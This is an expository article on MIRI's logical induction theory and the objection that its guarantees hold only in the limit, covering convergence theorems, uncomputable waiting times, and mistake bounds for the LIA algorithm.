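# The "only in the limit" objection to logical induction

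## What a logical inductor is and what it guarantees

Logical induction, developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a theory of how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a single test of good reasoning about such statements, proves that a computer program can pass it, and derives many desirable properties from the test. Nearly all of these properties describe what happens eventually if the reasoner runs forever, which leads to the objection that the theory holds "only in the limit." The objection needs care because that phrase covers two different kinds of guarantee.

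### Uncertainty about logical facts

Garrabrant and colleagues introduce the problem with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows exactly which program the computer runs can still be unsure of the output for two reasons. A coin toss she did not see may have determined the input, in which case thinking will not help and she has to look at the coin. Or the program may work out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and she has not done the calculation, so she has all the information she needs and lacks only the time to use it. This second kind of uncertainty, about what follows from things one already knows, is called logical uncertainty.

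Most people handle logical uncertainty easily. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) asks readers for the 10^100th digit of π and expects them to assign a probability of about one tenth to each possible answer, even though the digit isn't random.

Ordinary probability theory rules out that attitude, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then φ follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1+1=2" implies it, and a reasoner who obeys the law must be at least as sure of φ as of "1+1=2." If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation. So φ must have probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and the sensible answer of 10% breaks the law either way. As Yuan explains, probabilities that obey all the laws amount to uncertainty about which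 of several mathematical structures satisfying the axioms is the real one. A provable sentence is true in every such structure, so it gets probability 1 from the start.

Garrabrant and colleagues trace the difficulty back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Some later writers, including the philosopher Ian Hacking, proposed suspending the law for any implication the reasoner has not yet proved. That removes the conflict but leaves open which probabilities the reasoner should use in the meantime.

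### Markets, traders and the criterion

*Logical Induction* starts from betting. A classic defence of the probability laws is that anyone who breaks them is open to a "Dutch book," a set of bets that each look fair to the bettor but together guarantee a loss. This standard is far too strict for mathematics, because a bookie who knows one theorem that the reasoner doesn't know can construct a Dutch book. Only a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of its beliefs is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the standard by limiting the bookie's computing power and by tolerating losses that do not grow without limit.

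On each day n, the reasoner posts a price P_n(φ), between 0 and 1, for every sentence φ. A price of 0.75 is both a probability of 75% and an offer to buy or sell, for 75 cents, a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. The sequence of prices P_1, P_2, and so on is the market, and a computer must be able to calculate it.

A deductive process runs in the background, slowly publishing a growing finite list of proved sentences. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. The prices are meant to anticipate this list.

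A trader is a strategy for betting against the market. Each day it receives the price history, including that day's prices, and places orders to buy and sell. The criterion considers only traders that run in polynomial time, meaning their computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Their orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a trader cannot jump from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents. Without this restriction, a trader could buy the sentence "my own price today is below 50 cents" when its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, leaving the market with no price at which to settle.

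A trader beats the market, or "exploits" it in the paper's term, if its possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are not. Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The deductive process publishes "1+1=2" on day 100. Until then, the published list does not rule out that the shares are worthless, so on day 99 the trader stands to lose $49.50. On day 100 every share becomes worth $1, which puts the trader $50 ahead, and each later day adds another 50 cents. The trader exploits this market because its possible loss never exceeds $49.50 while its gain grows without limit.

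The general definition works the same way. On each day, the trader's holdings have a value under every labelling of sentences as true or false that follows the rules for "and," "or" and "not" and agrees with the list published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all such labellings, are bounded below but not above.

Labellings matter because a trader can profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. In another of the paper's examples, a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. If the process then publishes "φ or ψ," every remaining labelling makes at least one set of shares worth $10, so the trader is at least $5 ahead even if the axioms settle neither φ nor ψ. One such profit, even of a million dollars, doesn't count as exploiting the market, because a trader must keep finding bargains so that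 its total gain grows without limit.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Any such market is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process by constructing one, an algorithm called LIA. Each day, LIA sets prices that leave a weighted mixture of traders almost nothing to gain. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, described LIA as "theoretical rather than practical." An objection to either the criterion or the algorithm need not apply to the other.

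### Limit properties

The criterion's most basic consequence for the market's long-run prices is that they converge. For every sentence φ, the prices P_1(φ), P_2(φ) and so on approach a single limit, P_∞(φ).

The proof is an arbitrage argument. Suppose the price of some sentence never settled. Then the price would fall below some level, say 40 cents, and rise above a higher one, say 60 cents, infinitely often. A trader could buy a share whenever the price was under 40 cents, sell it once the price passed 60 cents, and repeat. The trader would earn at least 20 cents each round, and an unlimited amount over infinitely many rounds, which the criterion forbids.

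The full proof fixes two problems in this sketch. It phases the orders in gradually to make them continuous, and it caps the trader's holdings at one share, because a trader that bought ten shares, then a hundred, then a thousand could lose an unlimited amount. With these fixes, if the two levels are p − ε and p + ε, the trader's cash on any day is at least −p plus ε/2 times the number of shares it has traded so far. If the price kept swinging between the levels forever, the number of shares traded would grow without bound, and so would the trader's cash.

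The argument rules out only endless swings. This trader might make $200,000 from a price that crossed both levels a million times before settling, and the market could still be a logical inductor.

The second limit property, limit coherence, is that the final prices P_∞ obey all the laws of probability. By a result of the logician Haim Gaifman from 1964, it is enough to check three conditions:

- Every theorem has a final price of 1.
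- Every refutable sentence has a final price of 0.
- If the axioms rule out that φ and ψ are both true, the final price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their two final prices.

If any of these failed, some trader could make a steady profit. For example, if the price of a theorem settled at 95 cents, a trader could wait until the deductive process had published the theorem and then buy a share every day, for a sure profit of about 5 cents each.

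Limit coherence is an odd achievement for research on logical uncertainty, because the limiting prices obey the same laws that ruled out such uncertainty in the first place. A reasoner who held those prices would be certain of every digit of π.

It is also a weak demand on the reasoner's conduct along the way. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that gives every sentence probability 0, works through all possible proofs in order, and raises a sentence to 1 when it finds a proof. In the limit this reasoner is right about every theorem and every refutable sentence, and it has never made a guess. (It fails the third condition on sentences that the axioms leave undecided. But full limit coherence was not new either, since Abram Demski had published a computable method that achieves it in 2012.)

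Their other example is a slow program, prg, that takes a number and returns a number. Anyone can see without running prg that "prg(7)=0" and "prg(7)=1" cannot both be true. Yet limit coherence allows a reasoner to give both claims 100% probability until prg finishes, even if that takes a thousand years, and to correct itself only then.

### Timely properties

*Logical Induction* therefore bases its main claim for the method on a different kind of theorem. A limit property describes how the price of a single sentence φ behaves as the days pass. A timely property concerns an infinite sequence of sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … and describes P_n(φ_n), the price of the nth sentence on day n. The sentences can get harder each day, so the reasoner cannot succeed by waiting for proofs.

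The central theorem of this kind is provability induction. If a program can generate a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, ..., producing φ_n in time polynomial in n, then P_n(φ_n) approaches 1 as n grows. If the sentences are refutable instead, P_n(φ_n) approaches 0.

Suppose a program prg always returns 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each n, the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write, but proving it by running prg on n may take an enormous amount of time. Provability induction still requires the price of the nth such sentence to be close to 1 by day n, for all large enough n. If the deductive process confirms that sentence only on day f(n), the market prices it near 1 at least f(n) − n days earlier, and this gap grows without limit when f grows quickly. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who receives unproved formulas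 from Srinivasa Ramanujan and starts to believe new ones on arrival after enough earlier ones have checked out.

The proof again describes a trader. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shortened version of the original paper, reduces the trader's strategy to a simple loop. For a fixed small margin ε > 0, the trader waits for a day n on which the price of φ_n is below 1 − ε, then buys one share. It holds the share until the deductive process confirms φ_n, when the share is worth $1 and the trader has made more than ε, and then it starts waiting again. The trader never has more than one unconfirmed share, so it never risks more than a dollar. If the price of φ_n were below 1 − ε on infinitely many days, the trader's profits would grow without bound. A logical inductor therefore has only finitely many such days for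 each ε > 0.

This rules out a reasoner that waits for proofs. Such a reasoner would price each φ_n at 0 on day n if φ_n had not yet been proved, so the trader would make a dollar per round indefinitely.

However, the rounds can be very far apart. In an example from the original paper, the first theorem takes 1 day to prove, the second 10 days, the third 100, and so on. If the market underprices every one of them, the trader buys φ_1 on day 1 and gets its confirmation the same day. It buys φ_2 on day 2 and waits until day 10. It then buys φ_10, whose proof arrives on day one billion. After a billion days of constant underpricing, the trader has completed three purchases. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose their traders to make the proofs easy, and that a cleverer trader would profit sooner. Still, the argument requires only that the profits go to infinity, however long that takes.

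The formal definition of "timely" has the same gap. Prices approach their targets in a timely manner if, for every margin ε, there is some day N after which P_n(φ_n) stays within ε of its target. The definition puts no limit on N and provability induction doesn't give its value, so the theorem guarantees only that the market will outpace deduction from some unspecified day onward.

Because of this gap, the guarantee may not constrain the price of an individual sentence. A related theorem covers sets of sentences of which exactly one is true, such as "prg(n)=0," "prg(n)=1" and "prg(n)=2." Their prices on day n must add up to nearly 1 once n is large enough. Limit coherence doesn't require this, but 7 may not be large enough, so the prices of the three sentences about prg(7) may still not add up to nearly 1 on day 7. Likewise, if sufficiently remote digits of π are as hard to predict as they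 look, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10% along a sequence of ever more remote digits, but the theorem doesn't determine the price for any one digit in the sequence.

The "only in the limit" objection is that guarantees of this form don't constrain what a logical inductor believes on any particular day, because that day may come before N. If so, a theory meant to describe good reasoning under limited time gives almost no information about how good the reasoning is at any time when someone might rely on it.

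## Why no theorem fixes the prices on a given day

The logical induction criterion does not imply any limit on N, or even rule out absurd prices on, say, day 1,000. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this in the paper that introduces the criterion. A theorem of either kind would have been one way to answer the objection.

### Overwriting the first million days

"Logical Induction" proves a theorem called closure under finite perturbations. If two computable markets with rational prices post the same prices on all but finitely many days, and one is a logical inductor over some deductive process, then so is the other. The altered prices can be arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, setting the price of every sentence to 0 on a logical inductor's 23rd day does not stop the market from satisfying the criterion.

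The same holds for much longer stretches. Some logical inductors, such as LIA, post a finite list of prices each day and price every unlisted sentence at 0. We can replace such an inductor's lists for the first million days with one that prices "1+1=2" at $0 and "1+1=3" at $1, then return to its original prices from day 1,000,001 on.

Each day, a trader can take one share of "1+1=2" for free and sell one share of "1+1=3" for $1. A million days of this earn the trader $2 million once the deductive process has settled both sentences. Larger orders could earn $2 trillion. But any particular trader orders a finite number of shares on each of those days, so its winnings from them are finite. To exploit the market, it needs gains that grow without limit, and these would have to come after day one million, when the original prices return. The early winnings don't help fund later trades, because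 the criterion already lets a trader risk any fixed sum.

The general proof is by contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues show how to turn any trader that exploits the overwritten market into one that exploits the original market, but no trader can exploit the original.

Running the same trader on the original market may not be enough, because a trader can go on reacting to old prices forever. It might, for instance, buy as many shares each day as the price of φ on day 1. If that price was 0.8 in the overwritten market and 0.3 in the original, the trader's orders would differ every day. The proof therefore uses a modified copy of the trader that works from a false record. Wherever the trader's strategy refers to a price from the first million days, the copy has the overwritten price written into its program. From day 1,000,001 on, the copy places the same orders in the original market as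 the trader places in the overwritten one, and at the same prices. Their total values can differ only because of the first million days, and by no more than some fixed amount. A fixed amount cannot turn unlimited gains into limited ones, or limited losses into unlimited ones, so the copy exploits the original market. (The table of false prices may be enormous, but it doesn't grow with n, so the copy still runs in polynomial time.)

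So for any day and any finite list of rational prices, some logical inductor assigns exactly those prices on that day. A theorem that assumes only the criterion therefore cannot rule out any such price on any single day, and no single value of N in provability induction works for all logical inductors.

Garrabrant and colleagues bring up the non-dogmatism theorem while discussing Cromwell's rule, the advice never to give probability 0 or 1 to a claim that logic has not settled. Logical inductors can break this rule on particular days, for example by becoming completely certain that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four. They obey it only in the limit, where the theorem guarantees that P_∞(φ) is below 1 if the axioms do not prove φ, and above 0 if they do not refute φ. The lower bound holds because of traders like one that spends 50 cents on φ when the price falls below 50 cents,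 another 25 cents when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. Each purchase gets it at least one share. If the price fell to 0 in the limit, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for $1 in total, and the deductive process would never rule out that they all pay.

None of this shows that LIA's early prices are absurd. A definite calculation produces them, and overwriting them gives a different logical inductor. But the calculation depends on choices the paper leaves open, including the order in which LIA lists the traders. On day n, LIA considers only the first n traders on its list. If the first million traders never placed an order, any prices would meet LIA's requirement for the first million days. With a better list, its prices might be sensible much sooner.

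### No computable waiting time

Closure under finite perturbations does not rule out a program that calculates the convergence times of one particular logical inductor. Given a sentence φ and a margin ε, the program would return a number of days, f(φ, ε), after which the price of φ is sure to stay above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no such program exists. Their result covers every logical inductor over a theory that can describe the behaviour of computer programs, such as Peano arithmetic, so it applies to LIA as well. If f were computable, a program could use it to decide whether any given φ is a theorem, by running two searches side by side:

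- The proof search goes through all possible proofs in order. If it finds a proof of φ, the program answers "theorem."
- The price search goes through all pairs of positive whole numbers b and n. It looks for a pair where n is greater than f(φ, 1/b) but the price P_n(φ) is still 1 − 1/b or lower. If it finds one, the program answers "not a theorem."

Suppose that f(φ, 1/100) is 5,000 and that φ costs 97 cents on day 5,001. A theorem would cost more than 99 cents by then, so φ is not a theorem.

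One of the searches always succeeds, and its answer is right. If φ is a theorem, the proof search eventually finds a proof, while the price search finds nothing because of how f was defined. If φ is not a theorem, the proof search finds nothing, but by non-dogmatism the price of φ converges to a value below 1. For a large enough b, the price stays below 1 − 1/b on all late days, including days after f(φ, 1/b), so the price search succeeds. The program would therefore decide whether any given sentence is a theorem. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do this for a theory of this strength.

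The proof assumes that f returns a number for every sentence, theorem or not. This is reasonable, because a program that named a day only after finding a proof of φ would be no use to someone without one. The proof also assumes that one function covers all sentences. It yields no contradiction for a narrower class in which a program can already tell theorems from non-theorems, such as claims about the outputs of programs that are certain to halt.

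The result is about single sentences, but it also applies to provability induction. The sequence φ, φ, φ, … is easy to generate, and if φ is a theorem, so is every member of the sequence. A program that could calculate N for every easily generated sequence would therefore also calculate f.

### How long a day is

Even a known value of N would be hard to interpret, because a "day" is only a stage of the calculation. The criterion doesn't limit how long the reasoner may compute before posting the next day's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues expect that a logical inductor that computes for longer each day can converge in fewer days, but they leave the size of this trade-off as an open problem. They also point out that they chose polynomial time for convenience, and that considering only traders that run in, say, n² steps would give "dumber" inductors that run faster.

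The forum post *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* shows that the numbering of days means little. It keeps only a logical inductor's prices from days 2^(2^n) (4, 16, 256, 65,536, about 4.3 billion, and so on) and thins out the deductive process in the same way. The thinned market is a logical inductor against exponential-time traders, a much stronger class of opponents.

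If an exponential-time trader exploited the thinned market, another trader could copy its nth move on day 2^(2^n) of the original market and do nothing on other days. Work that is exponential in n is at most polynomial in 2^(2^n), so the copying trader would run in polynomial time and exploit the original market, which is impossible.

Day 5 of the thinned market is day 4.3 billion of the original, so it has the same prices and takes the same amount of computing to reach. A guarantee of good prices "by day 5" would therefore mean nothing without a limit on the computing time per day. Renumbering the days also doesn't remove the uncomputable waiting time. A market that withstands exponential-time traders also withstands polynomial-time ones, so the same proof applies to it.

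Computing time per day can also make a lasting difference to the prices. Another forum post, *the set of logical inductors is not convex*, constructs two logical inductors for Peano arithmetic, P and P′. It uses sentences φ_n that each mean "P's price for φ_n on day n is below 50 cents." Each φ_n is true if P prices it below 50 cents and false otherwise, so the best P can do is approach 50 cents. P′ faces traders with enough time to calculate P's prices and work out whether each φ_n is true, so P′ must price these sentences close to $1 or $0. Both markets satisfy the criterion, but their prices for φ_n on day n continue to differ however large n gets.

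The post was written to show that a mixture of two logical inductors need not be a logical inductor. An equal mixture of P and P′ prices φ_n at about 75 cents when it is true and about 25 cents when it is false. A trader could gain about 25 cents on every sentence by buying when the price is well above 50 cents and selling when it is well below. The mixture therefore fails the criterion, even though its prices for these sentences are closer to the truth than P's.

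### Final prices that fail the test

More surprisingly, a polynomial-time trader can exploit a reasoner that posts the limiting prices P_∞ every day from day 1. The definition of exploitation covers this case because it applies to any sequence of prices, computable or not.

Suppose the language has symbols for an infinite string of bits that the axioms don't constrain. For each m, there are 2^m sentences of the form "the string begins with these m bits," and exactly one of them is true. P_∞ obeys the laws of probability, so the prices of these sentences sum to 1, and at least one price is at most 1/2^m. At m = 20, for example, there are over a million sentences, and at least one has a price below a ten-thousandth of a cent.

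The trader works through all these sentences, level by level. Each day it sells whatever it holds and spends $1 on the next sentence. Because prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, so it never has more than $1 at risk. When it reaches the cheap sentence at m = 20, its dollar buys over a million shares. The axioms never refute that sentence, so those shares could be worth more than $1 million in a world consistent with the deductive process. At higher levels the possible value grows without limit while the possible loss stays at $1, so the trader exploits the market. In an actual logical inductor, the prices of sentences the trader has only just reached can still be moving, so it may not get its dollar back each time.

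A market that posts the limiting prices, P_∞, from the first day is coherent in the limit but fails the criterion, so the criterion must also restrict the prices before the limit. Yet a market can post absurd prices for a million days and still pass, because no finite number of days can make a market fail. A reasoner that posted a finite list of close approximations to P_∞ for a million days and then switched to LIA would also pass.

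Some researchers took the failure of P_∞ as a sign that the criterion is too strict. One suggestion was to count a trader as exploiting the market only if its value tends to infinity in some possible world, since the trader above is down $1 most of the time and its value spikes only occasionally. Constant prices would probably still be exploitable under this definition. A more careful trader could look for a sequence of sentences such that, for each n, the conjunction of the first n has a probability of at most 1/2^n, and spend 1/2^n dollars on each conjunction. If all the sentences were true, it would hold an unlimited number of winning shares at a total cost of no more than $1.

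Another reply is that the criterion can be weakened so that constant prices satisfy it, and that the change matters little. According to this reply, which rests on unpublished work, any method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one, so only markets tailored to a single deductive process would benefit. P_∞ is tailored in this way because it already contains every theorem that its deductive process will ever publish. If the reply is right, the original criterion excludes P_∞ for a good reason, since a reasoner that starts with all the answers is not learning. That would defend how the criterion treats the path as a whole, but the criterion would still not restrict the prices on any given day.

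### Whether asymptotic results are ordinary

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged much of this in 2016. They write in their introduction that the properties hold in the limit or asymptotically, "with poor convergence bounds," and that some error terms vanish only slowly. They later add that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds" and are not meant for practical use.

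"Logical Induction" lists 17 features that earlier writers wanted from a reasoner about mathematics, and counts approximate coherence among the 12 that LIA achieves. That claim is harder to reconcile with the admissions above, because the paper says good reasoning needs approximate coherence "at finite times," while its theorem provides it only from some unspecified day onward. The paper accepts that readers may disagree about how well LIA achieves such features.

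Garrabrant and colleagues defend logical induction by comparing it with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of inductive inference. Solomonoff's ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis about its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates by Bayes' theorem. No computer can run it, but its basic recipe of consulting many experts, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning. They hope logical induction will supply a similar recipe for uncertainty about logic. The comparison is fair on practicality. But Solomonoff's predictor also does as well as any computable predictor up to a constant amount of error, and the theorems about timely learning give no such constant.

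Defenders of the theory also argue that "only asymptotic" is hardly a criticism, since much of theoretical computer science is asymptotic. They see LIA as proof that one computable method can have all these properties together. They point to neural networks as a precedent. Statistical learning theory guarantees that choosing the network with the fewest errors on the training data works well, given enough data. Finding that network is intractable in general, so engineers use gradient descent, which works well for reasons that theorists cannot fully explain. Researchers might find an efficient relative of LIA in the same way.

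An existence proof is useful here because some combinations of desirable properties are impossible. For example, one of the 17 features is that a reasoner who sees more and more true instances of "every number has property ψ" should become certain of the general claim. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can have this feature and also be coherent in the limit. It was therefore not obvious in advance that a single method could have as many as 12 of the features, as LIA does.

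Critics answer that an asymptotic result is encouraging only in areas where good finite results usually come with it. An algorithm that takes n^12 steps is too slow to use, but a practical version may well follow. If a problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, an exponential-time algorithm gives no reason to expect an efficient one. Critics consider logical induction worse off still, because even a computable bound on the waiting time is impossible. An approximation might finish each day's work quickly but still need far too many days to reach trustworthy prices. The theorems about patterns don't help, since they also guarantee only that each pattern will hold eventually.

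The critics are right that these theorems give little reason to expect good prices within any reasonable time. But the waiting time is also uncomputable for every other computable method whose probabilities approach 1 for every theorem of Peano arithmetic and 0 for every refutable sentence. If a program could calculate how long to wait for each sentence, it could wait that long, check whether the probability was above one half, and so separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. Logicians have proved that no program can do this, so a better algorithm cannot remove the problem. Useful bounds may still exist for narrower classes of sentences, but the 2016 paper does not give any.

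## Bounds on total error at finite times

The algorithm LIA guarantees a fixed limit on how much each trader can win against it, which the logical induction criterion does not. Garrabrant and colleagues do not state this limit, but it follows from their proof that LIA satisfies the criterion. The limit partly answers a more precise version of the "only in the limit" objection, which a critic who signs as Rob made in a Tumblr post and defended in the forum thread *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*.

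### Why no single day covers every pattern

Rob criticizes the definition of exploitation, which depends only on whether a trader's gains can grow without limit, not on how quickly the market closes off the opportunity. A theorem that rests on this definition alone can therefore guarantee only pointwise convergence, in which the market eventually learns each pattern, but the day by which it does so can differ between patterns. Under uniform convergence, the market would learn all the patterns by the same day.

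Suppose a market learns one pattern by day 10, another by day 100, a third by day 1,000, and so on. It eventually learns every pattern, but on day 1,000 it has learned only three of infinitely many. The same worry applies to LIA, because on day n it considers only the first n traders on its list. If LIA has not yet reached a trader, we can't infer anything about today's prices from the fact that this trader can't exploit it.

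Rob compares two ways of finding a root of a function, a number at which the function equals zero. Newton's method uses the function's slope to improve each guess. For x² − 2, whose positive root is √2, it gets from a guess of 1.5 to eleven correct decimal places in three steps. The other method tries fractions one by one in an arbitrary order. If the function is continuous, this also gets arbitrarily close to a root, but it may take billions of steps to get two decimal places right. Both methods converge, so a proof that a method converges is no reason to expect it to be as fast as Newton's.

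Kosoy, who had written a paper on a similar forecasting method, objected to the comparison because it is obvious that some method will converge to a root, but it was not obvious that any market could satisfy a criterion like this one. Kosoy also argued that convergence should not be uniform. If two models of the world make the same predictions until day one million, nobody can tell which is right before then, so some patterns must take longer to learn than others.

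Another participant in the discussion argued that a uniform guarantee is impossible, such as a guarantee that after some day no trader can increase its money by more than 1%. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 sentences is true and the market cannot determine which, so it prices each at a tenth of a cent. Some trader happens to have the true sentence written into its program. It spends $1 on 1,000 shares and ends up with $1,000. New questions of this kind keep arriving, so there is no day after which every trader's winnings are small.

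This example doesn't reveal a flaw in the market, because for each trader with the right answer built in, 999 similar traders have a wrong one and lose their dollar. A pointwise guarantee can cover a lot because, as the same participant pointed out, a single trader can check many things at once, such as the coherence of a growing set of sentences and a growing number of statistical patterns.

Rob was not persuaded. He took the impossibility of the obvious stronger guarantee as a sign that MIRI's researchers should not have defined good reasoning in terms of traders. But the example of the 1,000 sentences rules out only a single bound for all traders, so each trader could still have its own.

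### How LIA sets its prices

LIA has three parts, which Garrabrant and colleagues call Budgeter, TradingFirm and MarketMaker.

Budgeter stops a trader from losing more than a fixed budget of b dollars. Each day it calculates how much the trader could have lost under every labelling of sentences as true or false that agrees with the proofs published so far. If the day's orders could push the total loss past b, Budgeter scales them down. If the trader could already have lost the full b dollars, Budgeter cancels its orders from then on. Budgeter doesn't change the orders of a trader whose possible losses always stay below b.

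TradingFirm combines all the traders into one. There is no general way to check whether a program runs in polynomial time, so TradingFirm pairs every program with every polynomial and cuts the program off when it exceeds the number of steps the polynomial allows. This produces a numbered list that includes every polynomial-time trader. For each trader k and each whole-dollar budget b, the combined trader includes a copy of trader k with that budget and multiplies the copy's orders by 2^(−k−b). With a $1 budget, the multiplier is 1/4 for trader 1 and 1/2,048 for trader 10. Trader k places no orders before day k.

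MarketMaker then searches for prices at which the combined trader has almost nothing to gain. Suppose the combined trader buys 10 × (0.6 − p) shares of φ when the price is p dollars. At 50 cents it buys one share, and at 70 cents it sells one. At 60 cents it places no order, so it can't gain anything. If it bought at every price, MarketMaker could charge $1, and a share bought for $1 never makes a profit.

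Because orders vary continuously with prices, suitable prices exist for all sentences at once. MarketMaker finds approximate ones by trying one finite list of prices after another until it reaches a list at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true. The combined trader can therefore gain at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, and so on, which is less than $1 in total by the end of any day.

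### A limit on each trader's winnings

Suppose trader k's possible losses stay below b dollars. Then Budgeter never changes the trades of the copy with budget b. If trader k would gain G dollars on its own, this copy contributes G/2^(k+b) dollars to the combined trader's gain.

The other copies can lose money, but not much. A copy of trader j with budget c loses at most c dollars before scaling, and so at most c × 2^(−j−c) dollars after it. Over all traders and budgets, these amounts add up to $2. The combined trader's gain is therefore at least G/2^(k+b) − 2. It is also less than 1, so

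G < 3 × 2^(k+b).

This bound holds on every day and under every labelling that agrees with the published proofs. It covers all of trader k's orders from day k onward.

If trader 10's possible losses are below $1, the limit is 3 × 2^11 = $6,144. At a profit of 10 cents per trade, it can complete about 61,000 trades before the opportunity must run out. The limit is about $6.3 million for trader 20. For trader 1,000 it is about 6 × 10^301 dollars, which is no practical restriction.

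The logical induction criterion alone does not bound total error at finite times. Overwriting LIA's first million days of prices produces another logical inductor, and a trader can win $2 trillion from it.

Learning theorists call this type of guarantee a mistake bound, because it limits the total error without restricting when the errors happen. In the thread, Kosoy stated a similar bound for forecasters that face a list of gamblers. It holds for any choice of weights for the gamblers and their budgets. If gambler k's possible losses stay below b, its winnings are at most the average budget divided by the product of gambler k's weight and the total weight of all budgets above b. With LIA's weights, the average budget is $2 and the bound is 2 × 2^(k+b) dollars, close to the limit above.

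The formula also shows that the enormous figure for trader 1,000 comes mostly from the choice of weights. If trader k had weight 1/(k(k+1)) instead of 2^(−k), the weights would still add up to 1, but the formula's limit for trader 1,000 with possible losses below $1 would be about $4 million. The limits for traders 2, 3 and 4 would be slightly higher.

Ordinary Bayesian prediction can lack this kind of protection. Suppose a sequence has a 1 in every even position and patternless bits in the odd positions, and a Bayesian predictor starts with two hypotheses:

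- Hypothesis A predicts every even bit correctly and gives each odd bit a 50% chance of being 1.
- Hypothesis B predicts every odd bit correctly, but for every fourth even bit it gives a 90% probability to 0. It gets the other even bits right.

Each mistake divides B's weight relative to A by 10, but each odd bit doubles it, so four odd bits multiply it by 16. The predictor therefore ends up putting almost all its weight on B and gets every fourth even bit wrong forever. With LIA's method, a trader could bet only on the even bits and profit from every such mistake. The limit on its winnings would also limit the number of mistakes, even if another trader on the list bet correctly on every odd bit.

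### Completed trades and bad days

A limit on a trader's winnings does not by itself limit the number of days with bad prices. The trader behind provability induction, for example, buys a theorem priced below 90 cents and waits for the proof before buying another. If this is trader 10 and every proof arrives by the next day, the trader makes at least 10 cents on each underpriced theorem, so LIA can underprice the theorems on only about 61,000 days from day 10 onward.

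In the earlier example, where each proof takes ten times as long as the last, trader 10 makes its first purchase on day 10, then waits until day one billion to buy another theorem. The proof of that theorem arrives on a day whose number has a billion digits. LIA could underprice every theorem in the meantime and lose as little as 20 cents of the $6,144.

A larger budget would let the trader buy many theorems before the first proof arrives, but it also raises the limit on the trader's winnings. With a budget of $100, trader 10 could win up to 4 × 10^33 dollars.

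Kosoy acknowledged that the bound for forecasters does not limit how long convergence takes. For LIA, no computable bound on the waiting time can cover every theorem. The mistake bound is most informative about questions that are settled quickly, because a trader can then collect its winnings and bet again. The timely properties of logical induction are supposed to also cover theorems that are proved only much later.

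### Which traders come first

Rob's main reply concerns the order of the list of traders. He imagines changing LIA so that it stops adding traders after number 3↑↑↑3, a tower of exponents (3^3^3 and so on) containing more than seven trillion 3s. The guarantees in the 2016 paper depend on an infinite list, so they no longer apply. But the prices stay exactly the same until day 3↑↑↑3, so nobody would ever see a difference. Rob concludes that the infinite list matters to the theorems but not to how well the algorithm works in practice.

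Kosoy answered that the shortened algorithm keeps its guarantees against every trader still on the list. Provability induction, for instance, needs only one trader for each sequence of theorems and each margin of error. If that trader is on the list, the prices of those theorems still come within that margin of $1. Rob replied that the shortened algorithm keeps only finitely many of the full algorithm's infinitely many guarantees, so someone would have to work out again what it can do.

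The mistake bound still holds after this change. Removing traders can only reduce the losses that offset trader k's gains, so the limit of 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars still applies to every trader that remains. So Rob's example is a good argument against relying on the criterion, but not against the bound. However, the bound is useful only for traders near the start of the list, and the 2016 paper doesn't specify which traders those are. If nonsensical strategies fill the first million places, the limits for the useful ones are too high to be informative.

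Kosoy proposed giving simpler traders more weight. Each trader is a program with a time limit, so its weight could be 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. These weights add up to at most 1 if no program in the language is the start of another. The limit on a trader's winnings would then be about 3 × 2^(L+b) dollars, so short programs would have low limits wherever they appeared on the list.

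This bound still allows huge winnings for traders with longer programs, but no method can guarantee a much lower bound for all of them. Suppose exactly one of 2^L sentences is true and the market can't tell which, so it prices each at about $2^-L. A trader needs about L bits to specify the true sentence, plus a fixed number of bits for the rest of its program. With $1, it can buy about 2^L shares of that sentence. Its winnings therefore grow with L as fast as the bound does.

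Program length also depends on the programming language. If translating from one language to another adds at most 100 bits, switching raises a trader's limit by at most a factor of 2^100, provided the translated program still meets its time limit. Kosoy did not know whether versions of LIA using different languages would post similar prices.

Rob and Kosoy used structural risk minimisation, a statistical method for choosing how complex a model should be, as a test case for their views. To fit a curve to data, for example, the method considers straight lines, then quadratics, then cubics, and so on. It weighs each class's fit to the data against a penalty for its flexibility. Rob argued that this order is not arbitrary, because flexibility appears in the formula for the error the statistician wants to reduce. LIA's list has no comparable justification.

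Kosoy responded that the method works with other orders too. A statistician could list hypotheses arbitrarily and let the nth class contain the first n of them. The error bound would still hold, but it would be loose if the best hypothesis came late in the list. The method does well with curves in practice because most real relationships are fairly smooth, so a simple curve usually fits. Kosoy thinks the order of LIA's traders likewise represents a judgement about which patterns are likely to matter.

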